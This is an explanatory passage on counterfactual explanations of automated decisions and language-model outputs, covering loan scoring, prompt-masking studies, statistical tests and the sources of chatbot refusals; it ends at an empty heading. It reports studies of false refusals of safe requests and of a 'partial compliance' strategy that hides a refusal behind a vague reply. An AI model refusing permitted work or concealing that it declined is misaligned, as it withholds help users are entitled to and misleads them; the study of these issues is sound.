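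The first answer changes two features and the second changes three, so the first ranks higher if fewer changes are better. But on a common measure of distance, the second is slightly closer to the original input, at 1.025 compared with 1.044. A lender that wanted to hide the role of sex could look at both answers before announcing that it ranks explanations by distance.

Hinns and colleagues found that auditors can rarely detect cherry-picked explanations, even with full access to the procedure for generating them. Even without cherry-picking, changing a search's settings or random seed can produce very different explanations, and in their experiments this variation was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. They recommend requiring a fixed, reproducible procedure instead of trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

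Another remedy is to report several answers. Wachter and colleagues start their search from different random points and suggest offering people a varied set of the results. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes narrowing a large set down to a Pareto front, which drops any answer if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Hinns and colleagues list five possible answers for the woman in their example. If the criteria were distance and the number of changes, only the two above would remain, and one of them mentions her sex.

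### Impossible inputs

A search can also produce inputs that could not exist. In the law school data, race was 0 for white students and 1 for black students, but some of the first inputs the search found had a race of 0.3 or −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then taking the closer result. In an experiment on diabetes risk, they kept every feature within the range found in the training data.

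Limits on single features do not rule out impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience. Images are harder, because tiny changes to many pixels can completely change a classifier's label while the picture looks the same to a person. The autoencoder in the 2018 method is one remedy. A simpler one is to use a real case, as *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) does by taking the most similar training example that has a different label. The investigator should still submit that example to the system, since its label in the data may differ from the system's output.

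An impossible input can still be a valid counterfactual. The network would have predicted an average grade for a student with a grade-point average of 8.4. But its training data included no such student, so that prediction reveals little about its predictions for real students.

### Explaining a decision and advising the applicant

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. An explanation that serves one of these aims may not serve another. Learning that the program would have approved her as a man may help a woman contest a refusal, but it does not give her anything she can change.

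Holding all other features constant makes sense when someone is checking for mistakes. If the lender recorded an income of 40 instead of 55, correcting the error would not change the applicant's age or savings. Wachter and colleagues use this argument to defend their method against the objection that it ignores how features affect each other. They add that building an accurate model of those effects is very difficult, and that explaining it to the public would be even harder.

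The objection is stronger when the applicant wants advice. Suppose a program starts each applicant at 50 points, adds 2 for each year of work experience, subtracts 1 for each year of age, and approves applicants with at least 35. A 30-year-old with 5 years of experience gets 30 points. The smallest increase in experience that would reverse the decision is 2.5 years, which would bring the total to 35. But after working for 2.5 years, the applicant would also be 2.5 years older and would have only 32.5 points. It would take 5 years to reach 35.

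Galhotra and colleagues therefore treat advice as a separate problem. The user lists the features that the applicant can change and rates how hard each change would be. Their method then finds the least difficult set of changes with a sufficiency score above a chosen level, such as 90 per cent. It accounts for a change's side effects on other features only if the user has listed the links between those features.

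### When the model changes

Advice also has to remain valid when the system changes, because a lender may retrain its program while the applicant is saving up. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a counterfactual robust if it remains valid after realistic changes to the model or data. It uses "stable" to mean that similar inputs get similar counterfactuals.

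Kostrzewa and Zięba tested robustness on four datasets. They trained five neural networks on each and generated explanations with several methods. They then made 200 altered versions of each network, for example by retraining it on a different sample of the data, retraining it from different random starting weights, or adding small random changes to the weights. They checked whether each explanation was still valid on the altered networks.

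Depending on the dataset, explanations from Wachter's method remained valid for 52 to 68 per cent of the altered networks. The lowest figure was for HELOC, a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO. Yet each type of alteration changed only 1 to 5 per cent of predictions on test cases, averaged over the datasets.

The explanations fail so often because the nearest input that reverses a decision only just does so. The applicant with an income of 55 scores exactly 100, and if the lender raised its threshold to 101, it would refuse him again. More robust methods look for answers with a margin of safety, so they demand larger changes. These are some of the results for HELOC, where the size of the change is the average over all features, each divided by its MAD:

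| Method | Still valid after the model changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training example | 83% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, standard setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

BetaRCE tests each candidate on a set of retrained networks, which an outsider would not normally have. RobX submits many slight variations of a candidate to the current system and accepts the candidate only if the variations reliably produce the foil. RobX needs only queries and some training examples, but *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that it depends on accurate probabilities from the system and needs careful tuning for each dataset.

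A robustness score for one kind of model change may not apply to another. On a breast cancer dataset, explanations from a method called APΔS remained valid 94 per cent of the time after small changes to the weights, but only 11 per cent of the time when Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained the network from different random starting weights. Their tests covered only small networks and numerical data with two possible outcomes.

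*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) argues that explanations valid for only one trained model can mislead people and undermine trust. This is a serious problem for advice about what to change, but less so for explaining a past decision, which depends only on the program in use at the time. An explanation that holds across several models may even be worse for this purpose, because it overstates how much the input needed to change.

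Even for a past decision, the explanation may depend on accidents of training. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, found that models with similar accuracy differ substantially in how much an input must change to alter their predictions, and in whether a suitable change exists. Replacing only the last part of a model, which turns its internal representation into a label, altered the counterfactuals but had little effect on accuracy. A lender could therefore truthfully tell an applicant that he needed 15 more in income, when an equally accurate model would have required 25.

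A single counterfactual also reveals little about how the same model treats other inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if the model could be any continuous function, then without some guarantee of stability, a counterfactual narrows down its other outputs no further than the original prediction already did. Learning that the lender would approve an income of 55 does not guarantee that it would approve 60, though an investigator with query access can submit 60 and find out.

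## Explaining text that varies from run to run

A program that scores loan applications returns one of a few answers, normally the same one for the same application, whereas a chatbot can write many different replies and often varies its reply to the same message. Suppose a tenant emails a letting agency that uses a chatbot to answer its emails. The tenant writes "My heating is broken again, please send someone", gets a curt reply, and asks why it was curt rather than polite.

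*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) lists four obstacles to explaining the curt reply to the tenant by looking for an input change that reverses the decision. The reply is text with no class label, so someone has to decide what counts as curt and how to measure it. Word order matters in her email, unlike the order of entries on a loan application. Changing an income from 40 to 55 still leaves a sensible application, but taking out "broken" leaves "My heating is again", so a removed phrase needs a replacement. The tenant might also have got a polite reply by sending the same email again.

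Most of this variation is deliberate, because the system picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the output should never change, but sometimes it does. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to servers that process several users' prompts together. Computers round the results when they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the number of prompts processed together can change that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. The rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

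### Editing the prompt and scoring the contrast

An early method called CELL deals with the missing class label by letting the user choose a score. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, look for the smallest edit to a prompt that makes this score high enough:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to g(x, y, x′, y′) ≥ δ

Here x is the original prompt and y is the model's response to it. The edited prompt is x′, and the response to it is y′. The distance d measures how much of the prompt has changed, much as it did for loan applications. The function g scores the contrast between the two cases, and δ is the score at which that contrast is large enough to count.

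CELL edits a prompt by hiding a few consecutive words and having a separate language model fill the gap. For example, "My heating is broken again" might become "My heating is broken downstairs". CELL then sends the edited prompt to the model under study and scores the response. It needs only the text of the responses, not their probabilities.

CELL is now part of an IBM toolkit that Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025), in *ICX360*, describe. The toolkit offers four scores:

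| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Preference | Which of the two responses is the better answer to the original prompt |
| Contradiction | Whether the new response contradicts the original one |
| Entailment | Whether the new response no longer follows from the original prompt |
| BLEU | How far the wording of the two responses differs, allowing for how much of the prompt changed |

The choice of score determines the foil. With the contradiction score, for example, CELL explains why the model gave this answer rather than one that conflicts with it. None of the four scores measures curtness, so the letting agency would have to supply a score that does.

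The simpler of the two search procedures, m-CELL, tries changing each part of the prompt in turn, keeps the edit with the best score, and repeats this with the remaining parts. Making three changes to a prompt of 20 parts takes 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 queries. That is manageable for an email, but a document of 2,000 parts would take 2,000 queries just to choose the first change. The full version of CELL therefore works within a fixed limit on queries. It samples some of the possible edits and uses the remaining queries to build on the ones that score well.

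CELL scores only one response per edited prompt, so variation between runs can look like the effect of an edit. Suppose a model contradicts its usual answer in 5 per cent of runs, whatever the wording. If CELL tried 50 edits that made no difference, the chance of at least one contradictory response would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. CELL would then report the edit that happened to precede the contradiction as the explanation. Running both the original prompt and the edited one several more times would expose the mistake.

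### Explaining how often something happens

Goethals and colleagues make repeated runs part of the definition. They show why by having GPT-2, a 2019 language model, respond 100 times to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average tone became positive, although the model still wrote many negative stories. "Horrible" therefore explains why the average was negative rather than positive. It would not explain why the model wrote very negative stories rather than almost none, because removing the word does not eliminate them.

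A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of elements in the prompt, such as words or sentences, chosen so that masking them moves a score past a threshold. The score summarises many outputs. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that masking only some of its elements would not be enough. This kind of minimality differs from finding the nearest input, because it doesn't measure how large each change is.

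The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times, classify each output, and combine the results into a score, such as the share of outputs with some trait.
2. If the score is above the threshold, replace one element with underscores, run the prompt the same number of times, and score it again. Repeat this for every element.
3. Report each element whose masking brings the score down to the threshold.
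4. Try combinations of the remaining elements, starting with the smallest, and skip any that contain a set already reported.

The search stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Goethals and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and on OLMo-2-1B, an even smaller one, in three case studies:

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News headlines | Unfinished sentences | Instructions for stories |
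| Elements masked | Words | Words | Sentences |
| Runs per version | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Score | Share of articles classed as right-leaning | Share of outputs classed as toxic | Average negative sentiment |
| Threshold | 5/10 | 5/100 | 0 |

In the political study, the models continued each headline into an article, and the classifier PoliticalBiasBERT labelled the article left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning articles. One was about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, and 8 of OLMo's 10 articles on it were right-leaning. Masking any one of "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced that number to 0, and masking either "challenges" or "to" reduced it to 1.

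The toxicity study used 100 runs because toxic outputs were rare. Most of the first 1,000 prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset never led to one. A sentence about the news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag led to toxic outputs in 9 of Llama's 100 runs. Masking the first word, "Under", reduced this to 0, and masking "high" reduced it to 2.

In the sentiment study, one prompt was a long argument comparing rights to owning a dog. Llama's stories for this prompt had an average negative sentiment of 0.96. Masking two sentences that each called some interference with dogs or their owners immoral lowered the average to 0. Explanations in this study typically contained about two sentences, whereas those in the other two studies were usually a single word.

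The search sometimes finds no explanation. This happened with a headline about the Israeli government closing Al Jazeera's channel, where all ten of Llama's articles were right-leaning. Goethals and colleagues suggest that such a result can mean the trait comes from the model itself rather than the wording. It can also mean the 60 seconds ran out before the algorithm reached the right combination.

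All these explanations concern how often an output has some trait. They don't establish what would have happened in one particular run.

### How many runs are enough

Goethals and colleagues describe their explanations as correct, meaning that the masked elements cause the trait. Ten runs are often too few to show this. Suppose the letting agency's chatbot gives 8 curt replies in 10 runs of the tenant's email, and 4 in 10 after someone masks "again". The rate has fallen below the threshold of 5 in 10, so "again" counts as an explanation.

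A Fisher exact test calculates how often randomly dividing the 20 replies into two groups of ten would split the 12 curt ones at least as unevenly as 8 and 4. This would happen 17 per cent of the time (a two-sided p of 0.17), so the result is weak evidence that the word matters. With 100 runs in each group and the same rates, 80 and 40 curt replies, p is less than one in a million.

If 8 of 10 runs of the original give curt replies, the count in 10 runs of the edited version has to fall to 2 before p drops below the usual cut-off of 0.05. A fall to 3 gives p = 0.07, as happened when masking "RFK" in the Kennedy headline reduced Llama's right-leaning articles from 8 to 3.

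Testing many words makes false alarms more likely. If an email has 20 words and none of them makes any difference, a cut-off of 0.05 gives up to a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter, assuming the tests are independent. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 20 words it becomes 0.0025. The difference between 80/100 and 40/100 easily passes, but the difference between 8/10 and 2/10 (p = 0.02) no longer does.

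The Kennedy headline has ten words, so its corrected cut-off is 0.005. OLMo's results for "Trump", "Democrat" and "accusation" all pass, with p = 0.0007. The results for "challenges" and "to" narrowly fail, with p = 0.0055.

A fixed threshold without any test is riskier still. Suppose a model writes right-leaning articles for a ten-word headline 70 per cent of the time, and masking any single word doesn't change that rate. Any ten runs have a 15 per cent chance of containing five or fewer right-leaning articles, which is few enough for the masked word to count as an explanation. Masking each of the ten words in turn, with ten runs each, would then produce at least one false explanation 80 per cent of the time. Chance can also make a pair of words look irreducible when one word would be enough. If masking a word leaves six right-leaning articles out of ten, that word does not count as an explanation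 by itself, so the algorithm may report it as half of a pair, although another ten runs might have produced only five.

Even a hundred runs can be too few when the trait is rare. Masking "Under" in the Breitbart sentence reduced toxic outputs from 9/100 to 0/100, with a p-value of 0.003. This just misses the cut-off of 0.0029, which is corrected for testing the sentence's 17 words. Selecting the most toxic of 1,000 prompts also favours those that happened to produce an unusually high number of toxic outputs, so another hundred runs would tend to produce fewer even with no word masked.

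An investigator can use fewer queries by running each version of the prompt a few times to pick candidate words, then testing only those words with a hundred runs each. For a 20-word email, ten runs of the original and of each version with one word masked take 210 queries. If three words look promising, a hundred fresh runs for each of them and for the original add 400. The total is 610 queries, compared with 2,100 for testing every word a hundred times, and the correction for multiple tests only has to cover three. The second stage needs fresh runs because the first runs were used to select the words, so they are biased in those words' favour. Alternating between the original and the edited prompts also keeps an unannounced model update from affecting only one version.

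Pooling many prompts gives firmer results than testing them one at a time. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in OLMo's explanations, relative to how common they were, and picked 100 new headlines rich in those words. OLMo's articles on them were right-leaning 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). This supports the list as a whole, but not any particular word on it. A similar check on toxicity was less convincing. New prompts built around five words from the explanations led to toxic output 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for prompts built around five words from the most toxic prompts. This difference means little because rates varied so much from prompt to prompt.

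### Testing for any change at all

Rauba and colleagues compare responses without choosing a trait. They collect several responses to the original prompt and several to the edited one, and convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how similar the original responses are to each other and to the edited prompt's responses. If the edit makes no difference, the two sets of similarities should look alike.

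To see whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, they pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate the gap. Repeating this many times shows how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as the real one. This takes no further queries because it reuses the same responses.

In one experiment, researchers asked models a medical question and told them to play a role. Acting as a doctor, a nurse or one of two other medical roles made no significant difference to the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Acting as a comedian changed only GPT-4's answers, and acting as a child changed only GPT-3.5's. Some of the smaller models also answered significantly differently in medical roles. Of the 72 comparisons, 18 were significant at the 0.05 level before any correction, compared with about four expected by chance.

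This test shows that the answers changed, but not how. In the tenant's case, a significant result could mean that the replies became politer, longer, or more likely to mention a plumber. Explaining why her reply was curt rather than polite still requires a measure of curtness.

### When the classifier is wrong

The measure is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula from medical statistics:

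true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the letting agency's case, sensitivity is the share of curt replies that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of polite replies that it doesn't flag. Suppose they are 0.9 and 0.7. If the classifier flags 80 per cent of replies to the original email, the true rate of curt replies is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 83 per cent. If it flags 40 per cent of replies to the edited email, the true rate is 17 per cent. The edit's effect is larger than the 40-point difference in flagged replies, because classifier errors that affect both versions equally shrink the measured difference.

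Classifier errors that affect the two versions differently can make it look as if the replies differ when they don't. Replies to the original email may open with "Sorry to hear your heating is broken again", and a classifier might mistake the "again" for sarcasm. Masking "again" in the email would then lower the measured rate without making any reply politer. The same could happen with headlines if PoliticalBiasBERT tends to label articles on certain topics as right-leaning, whatever they say. Goethals and colleagues treat the language model and the classifier as one combined system, so their explanations may not hold for the language model alone.

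The remedy is to have people label some outputs from both versions and estimate the classifier's errors separately for each. For a classifier that has the error rates above and flags 30 per cent of outputs, Lee and colleagues calculate that narrowing the 95 per cent confidence interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples, however many times the model runs. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses the same kind of correction for free-text answers.

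No formula can make a score of zero reliable if the classifier misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about automated checks on customer-service agents. The point also applies to the toxicity study, where masking a word often led to 0 toxic outputs in 100. If a classifier caught only one toxic output in five, a prompt that produced toxic outputs 15 per cent of the time would still score 0/100 about one time in twenty.

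### What masking itself changes

In the political study, OLMo's articles on the headline "Boeing whistleblower from Kansas is 2nd to die in past 2 months" were right-leaning in 7 runs out of 10. Masking any one of the words "from", "is", "2nd", "to" or "die" reduced this to 0. Each of these differences passes the corrected test, so chance is an unlikely cause. But the word "from" is also unlikely to make an article right-leaning. A likelier cause is the row of underscores that replaces the masked word, which may make the headline look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and the model may then write something other than a news story. The explanation is valid, because masking the word does change the output, but it attributes the change to the missing word rather than to the underscores.

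Other experiments confirm that damaged inputs push models towards particular answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked language models whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. On one dataset, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one particular answer for 87 per cent of the damaged pairs, compared with 52 per cent of the intact ones. Its raw answers kept only 22 per cent of its advantage over guessing, but correcting for the shift towards one answer raised this to 49 per cent. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from that shift and not from missing information. Removing every noun is far more drastic than masking one word, but Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe the same problem in medical images, where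 blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan led a classifier to answer "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

Researchers disagree about the best replacement. *COFT* (2026) argues that a neutral marker is best because deleting a phrase disturbs the grammar and swapping it for another adds new information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. OLMo's results for the Boeing headline are evidence against this, at least for underscores. Goethals and colleagues got similar results with the models' own mask tokens, but those also leave a visible gap.

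*LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gap with fluent text, as CELL does, and reports that this gives more stable explanations than deleting words. But if replacing "again" with "downstairs" makes the replies polite, the cause may be the absence of "again" or the presence of "downstairs". The result supports only the narrower claim that the chatbot was curt because the email contained "again" rather than "downstairs".

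Goethals and colleagues also ran two tests that replaced words instead of blanking them out. They swapped the 20 suspect words in their 100 headlines for synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The share of right-leaning articles fell from 49.8 to 31.4 per cent. This is better evidence that the words matter, since the new headlines read normally, but they did not compare the result with the effect of swapping other words.

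The sentiment study did include such a comparison. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered OLMo's average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement came from paraphrasing itself. In about a third of cases, the randomly chosen sentences included one from the explanation, which would narrow the gap. Goethals and colleagues add that the model they used for paraphrasing tends to make text more positive.

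An investigator could test versions of the tenant's email with "again" deleted, masked with underscores, or replaced by "today" or "this morning", running each version a hundred times. As a control, he could add a row of underscores to the original email without removing anything. If the replies become politer in every version except the control, "again" probably made them curt. If the control has the same effect as masking the word, the underscores caused that effect.

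## Explaining a language model's refusal

Suppose the tenant asks the letting agency's chatbot how to relight her boiler and it replies, "I can't help with that." The language model may have learned in training to decline questions about gas appliances. A separate safety filter may have blocked her message or the model's reply. The agency, which is the operator (the business that deploys the model), may have told the chatbot not to give repair advice. The chatbot may help only tenants who have logged in, or it may lack a tool for looking up which boiler she has or its manual.

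### Where a refusal comes from

Different evidence points to each of these sources:

| Source | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model still refuses without the agency's instructions or any filter |
| Safety filter | The provider's service returns no text, or a code that marks a safety block |
| Operator's instruction | The refusal disappears when the agency removes the instruction |
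| Account restriction | The same question gets an answer from another account |
| Missing tool | The tool is not on the system's list, or the log shows a failed call |
| Missing knowledge | The refusal disappears when the tenant pastes in the manual |

The tenant can log in or paste in the manual, but only the agency can remove its instructions, and usually only the provider can switch off its filter. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter.

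In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models through an API. In 58 of the 3,200 cases, the provider's filter blocked the request and the model returned no reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 accounted for 19 blocks each, and the open-weight models from Meta and Qwen had none. A programmer can tell such a block from a refusal that the model wrote, but a user can't if the app shows the same stock apology for both.

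Operators' instructions are often hidden too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's system messages first, developers' instructions second and users' requests third. Users may not know that the first two exist, and developers may not know what OpenAI's messages contain. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of an airline that tells its chatbot not to discuss the current weather. The chatbot would refuse a passenger who asks about the weather, although the same model would answer in another app.

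Rules can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's system-level rules can vary with a user's age, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced two access tiers for approved computer-security defenders. It can be just as hard to tell what information the model lacks. ChatGPT drops some of the text in a very long conversation, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

Changing one condition at a time fails when either of two causes is enough to produce the refusal. If the model would decline to discuss gas boilers anyway, it still refuses after the agency's ban on repair advice is removed, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the ban has no effect. Removing both causes would reveal the overlap, but a tenant who sees only "I can't help with that" can't run that test.

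### Killing a process and stopping it

A programmer asks an assistant how to kill a frozen process, a program that no longer responds, and the assistant refuses. When he asks how to stop a frozen process, it answers. "Kill" is the ordinary technical term, so this is a false refusal, the refusal of a safe request. If repeated runs rule out chance, the change from "kill" to "stop" is why the assistant answered the second request but not the first.

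The pair leaves open why the word matters. The system may react to "kill" wherever it appears. It may be wary of the topic, because forcing software to shut down could be sabotage and "stop" sounds gentler. Or it may take "kill" to mean violence unless the context makes the computing sense obvious. Three more harmless questions would separate these possibilities:

| Question | Word | Topic | Lack of context |
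|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen process? | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I stop a frozen process? | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| How do I force a frozen process to quit? | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| How do I kill the weeds on my patio? | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| A Python script has frozen and my laptop fan is roaring. How do I kill the process? | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

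The results might fit none of the columns. For example, if the assistant refuses the first and last questions but answers the rest, it reacts to "kill" only when combined with a process. The investigator should also try several questions of each kind, since weeds might be a special case. The last question is longer than the first, so it needs a control with an equally long but irrelevant opening, such as a remark about lunch.

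These tests identify the feature of the prompt that triggers the refusal, but not the component that reacts to it. A filter that searches for "kill" and a model trained to avoid the word would give the same results.

A test set also needs requests that the system should refuse, because a system that answered everything would have no false refusals. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first test suite designed for false refusals.

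### Personas and other causes of false refusals

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues studied whether naming a type of person in a prompt makes false refusals more likely. One of their prompts asked whether a person of a given kind would classify a text as offensive. They varied four factors:

- **Model:** 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.
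- **Task:** deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), judging politeness, or judging offensiveness.
- **Persona:** 15 descriptions based on gender, race, religion or disability.
- **Wording:** nine versions, of which three allowed an open answer and six asked for only a label.

For each text, the study drew ten of the 135 combinations of persona and wording at random, because testing them all would have taken too long. This gave about 127,000 prompts per model. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and no one checked the counts by hand.

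On average, the models refused 14.7 per cent of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6 per cent of the politeness prompts and 1.4 per cent of the inference prompts. The highest rate was 87 per cent, for Llama2-13B on offensiveness. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, but Gemma2-9B refused 13 per cent of the offensiveness prompts, up from 0.2 per cent for Gemma-7B.

The researchers ranked the four factors using a sensitivity measure based on the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. For an outcome with only two values, the measure is the average gap between the refusal rate at each setting of a factor and the overall refusal rate, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

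Before scaling, the published refusal rates vary by about 9 percentage points across models, 5 across tasks and 2 across personas, around an overall rate of 7 per cent. Most of the variation across models comes from the two Llama 2 models. Without them, the variation falls to 2.6 points across models and 1.9 across tasks, so the model still matters more than the task, but only slightly.

The ranking does little to explain why a particular model refused. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17 per cent of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and none of those without one. Nearly all these refusals came from the three open wordings, where its rate was 52 per cent. Its refusals therefore depended on both the persona and the open wording. Llama2-13B refused 87 per cent with a persona and 75 per cent without, so personas explain few of its refusals. Unlike Qwen, it refused less often with the open wordings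 than with the others. These opposite effects partly cancel out when averaged over models, which may be why wording ranked last.

The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a refusal when the other factors stay the same:

| Factor | Compared with | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness task | Inference task | 4.16 | 64 |
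| Politeness task | Inference task | 2.06 | 8 |
| Black persona | Atheist persona | 2.62 | 14 |
| White persona | Atheist persona | 2.18 | 9 |
| Transgender woman persona | Atheist persona | 1.37 | 4 |
| Muslim persona | Atheist persona | 1.31 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama2-13B | −3.59 | 0.03 |

If a model refuses 1 per cent of a set of prompts with the atheist persona, multiplying the odds by 14 raises the refusal rate to about 12 per cent. The coefficient for "man" is close to zero, though the paper gives it as 0.06 in one place and −0.06 in another. The largest coefficients in magnitude, −19.34, are for two Qwen2.5 models that almost never refused, and they are not statistically significant.

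The answer to "why did it refuse with a Black persona?" depends on the foil, which here is the persona used for comparison. The odds of refusal are 14 times as high as with the atheist persona, but only about 1.5 times as high as with the white persona. This suggests that mentioning race accounts for much of the effect. The prompts asked what a Black or white person would say, so some models may have declined to generalise about a race. Some people would call that refusal reasonable rather than false.

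Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas. That is a fair conclusion about the average effect, but personas accounted for nearly all the refusals of Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B on the offensiveness task.

### The reasons models give

Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason the model stated. A bare refusal gives no reason. A capacity-based one cites a missing ability, tool or piece of information, a policy-based one cites the system's rules, and an ethics-based one calls the request harmful, improper or illegal. Of the 2,461 refusals that the models wrote, 70 per cent were ethics-based, 23 per cent bare, 6 per cent policy-based and 1 per cent capacity-based. The mix varied widely between models:

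| Model | Bare | Policy | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 3% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 3% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 12% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 21% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 4% | 92% |

GPT-4o and the two Llama models are older than the others and often refused with much the same template. Across the other 13 models, only 9 per cent of refusals were bare. Newer models also apologise less. GPT-4o apologised in 94 per cent of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 4 per cent. Across all 16 models, 55 per cent of refusals offered help with something else, and 39 per cent went on to provide a safer alternative.

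A GPT-5.5 model sorted the replies and matched human labels for the stated reason in 72 of 77 test cases. When a refusal gave several reasons, only the one closest to the words of refusal counted, so a reply could mention a policy and still be classed as ethics-based. All the requests were harmful, so the shares may differ for refusals of harmless requests.

Newer models therefore give users more information about why they refused, provided that the stated reason is accurate. Users can't confirm that from the text alone. But if the assistant tells the programmer that it won't help with violence, he at least learns that it seems to have misread his question.

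### Four answers to the same user

The assistant could give the programmer four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Example | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "I can't help with that." | Guess |
| Policy category | "This falls under our rules on violence." | Point out that the category is wrong |
| Triggering feature | "The word 'kill' caused this refusal." | Report the precise fault, or rephrase |
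| Acceptable change | "I can answer if you ask how to stop the process." | Get his answer |

The third explanation is contrastive and the fourth is counterfactual. The fourth gets him an answer fastest, but it may not reveal the fault. If lack of context caused the refusal, mentioning the laptop fan would also have worked, so suggesting that he write "stop" would not tell him what was wrong. If the refusal came from an account restriction, rewording won't help, and the acceptable change is to get approval.

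User studies support giving some reason, though none tested the third or fourth kind of answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people read requests with an assigned innocent or malicious motive and rated prepared replies. They liked full answers best and bare refusals least. They rated refusals with a reason higher than bare ones, especially on transparency.

Participants' favourite refusal strategy was one the researchers call partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply that looks cooperative and never mentions refusing. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did. But it is the worst strategy for explanation, because a user who doesn't notice a refusal won't ask for a reason.

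Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals over a longer session. Each of their 599 participants saw responses to 18 factual questions, with zero, two or four refusals among them. The reasons given for refusing were too little information or conflicting information, so the results concern missing knowledge and not safety rules. Among people who saw two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

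Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A better test would be whether people can identify a mistaken refusal and get it corrected, which neither study measured.

### What companies say and what they withhold

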